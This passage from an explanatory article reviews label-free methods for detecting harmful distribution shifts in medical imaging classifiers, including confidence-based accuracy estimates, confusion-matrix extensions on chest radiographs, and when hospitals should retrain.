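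On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the second version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors without the calibration step detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, the calibrated method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler one 1%. Another test used photographs of faces and a classifier that does badly on blond men. When blond men became more common in the stream, the calibrated monitor behaved much more like one given the true errors than the simpler monitor did.

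There is no comparable evidence from medical images. Badea and colleagues tried the calibration step on chest radiographs, but they consider their error predictor too weak for a fair test because it explained less than a tenth of the variation in error.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An estimate of current accuracy would be more useful to a hospital than an alarm, and the classifier's own confidence gives an easy way to compute one. For a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 for disease means 90% confidence in "diseased", and a score of 0.2 means 80% confidence in "healthy". If the scores are calibrated, average confidence equals expected accuracy, so a batch with an average confidence of 0.85 should contain about 85% correct answers, but scores are rarely that well calibrated on new data.

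Two methods correct for this with a labelled reference set. One of them, difference of confidences, starts from the accuracy on the reference set and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If accuracy was 87% and average confidence has dropped from 0.92 to 0.88, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

The other method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If that accuracy is 87%, then 87% of the reference images exceed the threshold. If 80% of the incoming images exceed it, the estimated accuracy on them is 80%.

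The model misclassifies some images above the threshold and correctly classifies some below it. These two groups are the same size in the reference set, so they cancel out, and the method assumes that they also do in the incoming batch. If 1,000 images from a new scanner include 100 misclassified images above the threshold and only 20 correctly classified images below it, the accuracy estimate will be 8 percentage points too high.

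A classifier's confidence is especially likely to mislead on unfamiliar images. As Roschewitz (2023) explains in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, output probabilities reflect uncertainty between overlapping classes, such as early pneumonia and a normal lung, but are a poor indicator that an image is of a kind absent from the training data.

### Confusion matrices for chest radiographs

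Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients are healthy. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) extends both methods to estimate the whole confusion matrix. The extended methods separately estimate the share of flagged images that are diseased (the precision) and the share of unflagged images that are healthy, then combine these with the counts of flagged and unflagged images to fill in the matrix. If a classifier flags 266 of 1,000 radiographs with an estimated precision of 32%, about 85 flags are correct. If an estimated 98% of the other 734 are healthy, the classifier missed about 15 diseased patients, and its sensitivity is about 85%.

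The team trained classifiers for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung on three public collections: CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH images. It tested each classifier on the collection it was trained on and on the other two. The accuracy estimates of all the methods were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on a classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others.

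An error of 5 points is larger than many of the losses a hospital would want to find. It would hide the three-point fall from a clinic that sends only adequate retinal photographs, but it should still reveal a loss as large as the tissue classifier's 12 points. Plain average confidence failed badly for precision and F1, probably because the scores were poorly calibrated. The confusion-matrix version of ATC transferred best overall.

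Two controlled experiments showed when the estimates go wrong. In one, the team added white vertical bars to the radiographs so that, in 80% of the training images, bars were present if there was fluid and absent if there was not. The classifier learned to rely on the bars, and its performance fell when the team made images that broke this pattern, the minority group, more common. The estimates also fell but stayed too high, because the classifier was still too confident about the images it got wrong. A hospital would therefore see that performance had fallen but underestimate the harm to the minority group.

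The other experiment started with fluid in 38% of patients and varied that share from 5% to 95%. No method performed well overall. The original versions of ATC and difference of confidences worked well for measures that don't depend on prevalence, such as sensitivity, but poorly for precision and F1. The confusion-matrix versions did better on precision and F1 than on sensitivity and similar measures, but their errors were still high.

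In the earlier example of the hazy patch, if every image with a patch gets the same score, doubling the prevalence of the disease raises the number of flagged images but not their scores. A method based on confidence therefore still estimates the precision at 32% and puts the accuracy at 76.3%, as if only the patches had become more common. The true values are 52% and 81.2%, so the hospital would believe that its accuracy had fallen by more than four points when it had risen slightly.

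Flühmann and colleagues recommend using the estimates together with tests that detect a shift and identify its type. The hospital still needs a two-sample test, because it has to rule out a prevalence shift before it can trust the estimate.

The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) handles changes in the inputs when their relation to the label stays fixed, but only for two-class models on tabular data. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* uses only the model's predictions, which suits closed commercial products. Its method is based on conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible answers to each prediction. The study tests it on mammography, dermatology and tissue images, including changes of institution and scanner.

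### Input shift and confidence in the pathology model

In Guan and Zhou's study of a vision-language model, the confidence index picked out the Hamamatsu site, the only hospital where the AUROC fell, but the measures of input shift did not. A second index based on entropy gave the same pattern as the confidence index. Guan and Zhou explain that a measure of input shift does not indicate whether images have moved towards the model's decision boundary or away from it, and a change of scanner can move them in either direction just as easily. At the Philips site, the scores for tumour and normal tissue remained well separated.

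The index correctly identified the hospital with the problem but would have badly understated its severity. The index equals twice the average confidence minus one, so its fall of 0.05 to 0.06 means average confidence dropped by about 3 percentage points. Difference of confidences would therefore estimate an accuracy loss of about 3 points. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but a model that loses 0.25 of AUROC on batches with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches has almost certainly lost much more accuracy than that.

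The balanced batches also helped. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as distance from 0.5 because half of their patches contained tumour. In a laboratory where most patches are normal, a change in the share of tumour patches could move the index without a loss of performance if the model is more confident about one class than the other.

The Philips hospital also supplied the shifted patches in the Detectron experiment. Ginsberg and colleagues' classifier lost 12 points of accuracy there, while the vision-language model did slightly better than on its reference hospitals. A test that uses only the patches would give the same result for both models. The Detectron trains other classifiers to disagree with the one being tested, so in principle it could distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one, but nobody seems to have run it on the vision-language model.

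### Measuring harm before the scanner arrives

When a hospital knows which change is coming, it can use redrawn images like those of Stammel and colleagues to estimate the harm in advance. The redrawn images keep the labels of the originals, so the hospital can measure the classifier's performance on them. On chest radiographs, the predicted changes in average precision correlated with the real changes at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations. The correlation was 0.95 when the scanner and the patients' sex changed together.

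Agreement on the ranking was only moderate, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49 (1 would mean identical rankings), probably because the method predicts the large losses from scanner changes well and the small ones from changes in patients less well. Stammel and colleagues report that demographic shifts had smaller and more variable effects, which made them harder to predict.

The method assumes that redrawing an image leaves the signs of disease intact. It also needs images from the new machine to train the generator, so it can't help with an unannounced software update or a new disease. It could make later alarms easier to interpret, because staff would already know whether switching to that machine worsens the classifier's performance.

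### Retraining only after harm

These methods would be most useful if they let a hospital retrain its classifier only after a harmful shift. There seem to be no clinical studies that retrained a model only after a label-free method had indicated harm. The studies of decline that Guan and colleagues review mostly had access to the outcomes, and many used patient records instead of images. In one, models that predicted deaths in hospital from 1.83 million discharge records in Maryland stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. Such a gradual decline could stay within the 5-point error of the radiograph estimates for a long time.

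Another study in the review followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable, but their calibration got worse because both the frequency of the condition and its relation to the predictors had changed. An estimate based on confidence would be unreliable here because it depends on calibration.

Retraining can itself cause what Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model updated on new patients loses performance on rare conditions or on groups it used to handle well. A hospital that retrained after every harmless alarm would take that risk repeatedly for no benefit. Until there is better evidence on medical images, a label-free signal of harm is a better reason to label a sample than to retrain the model.
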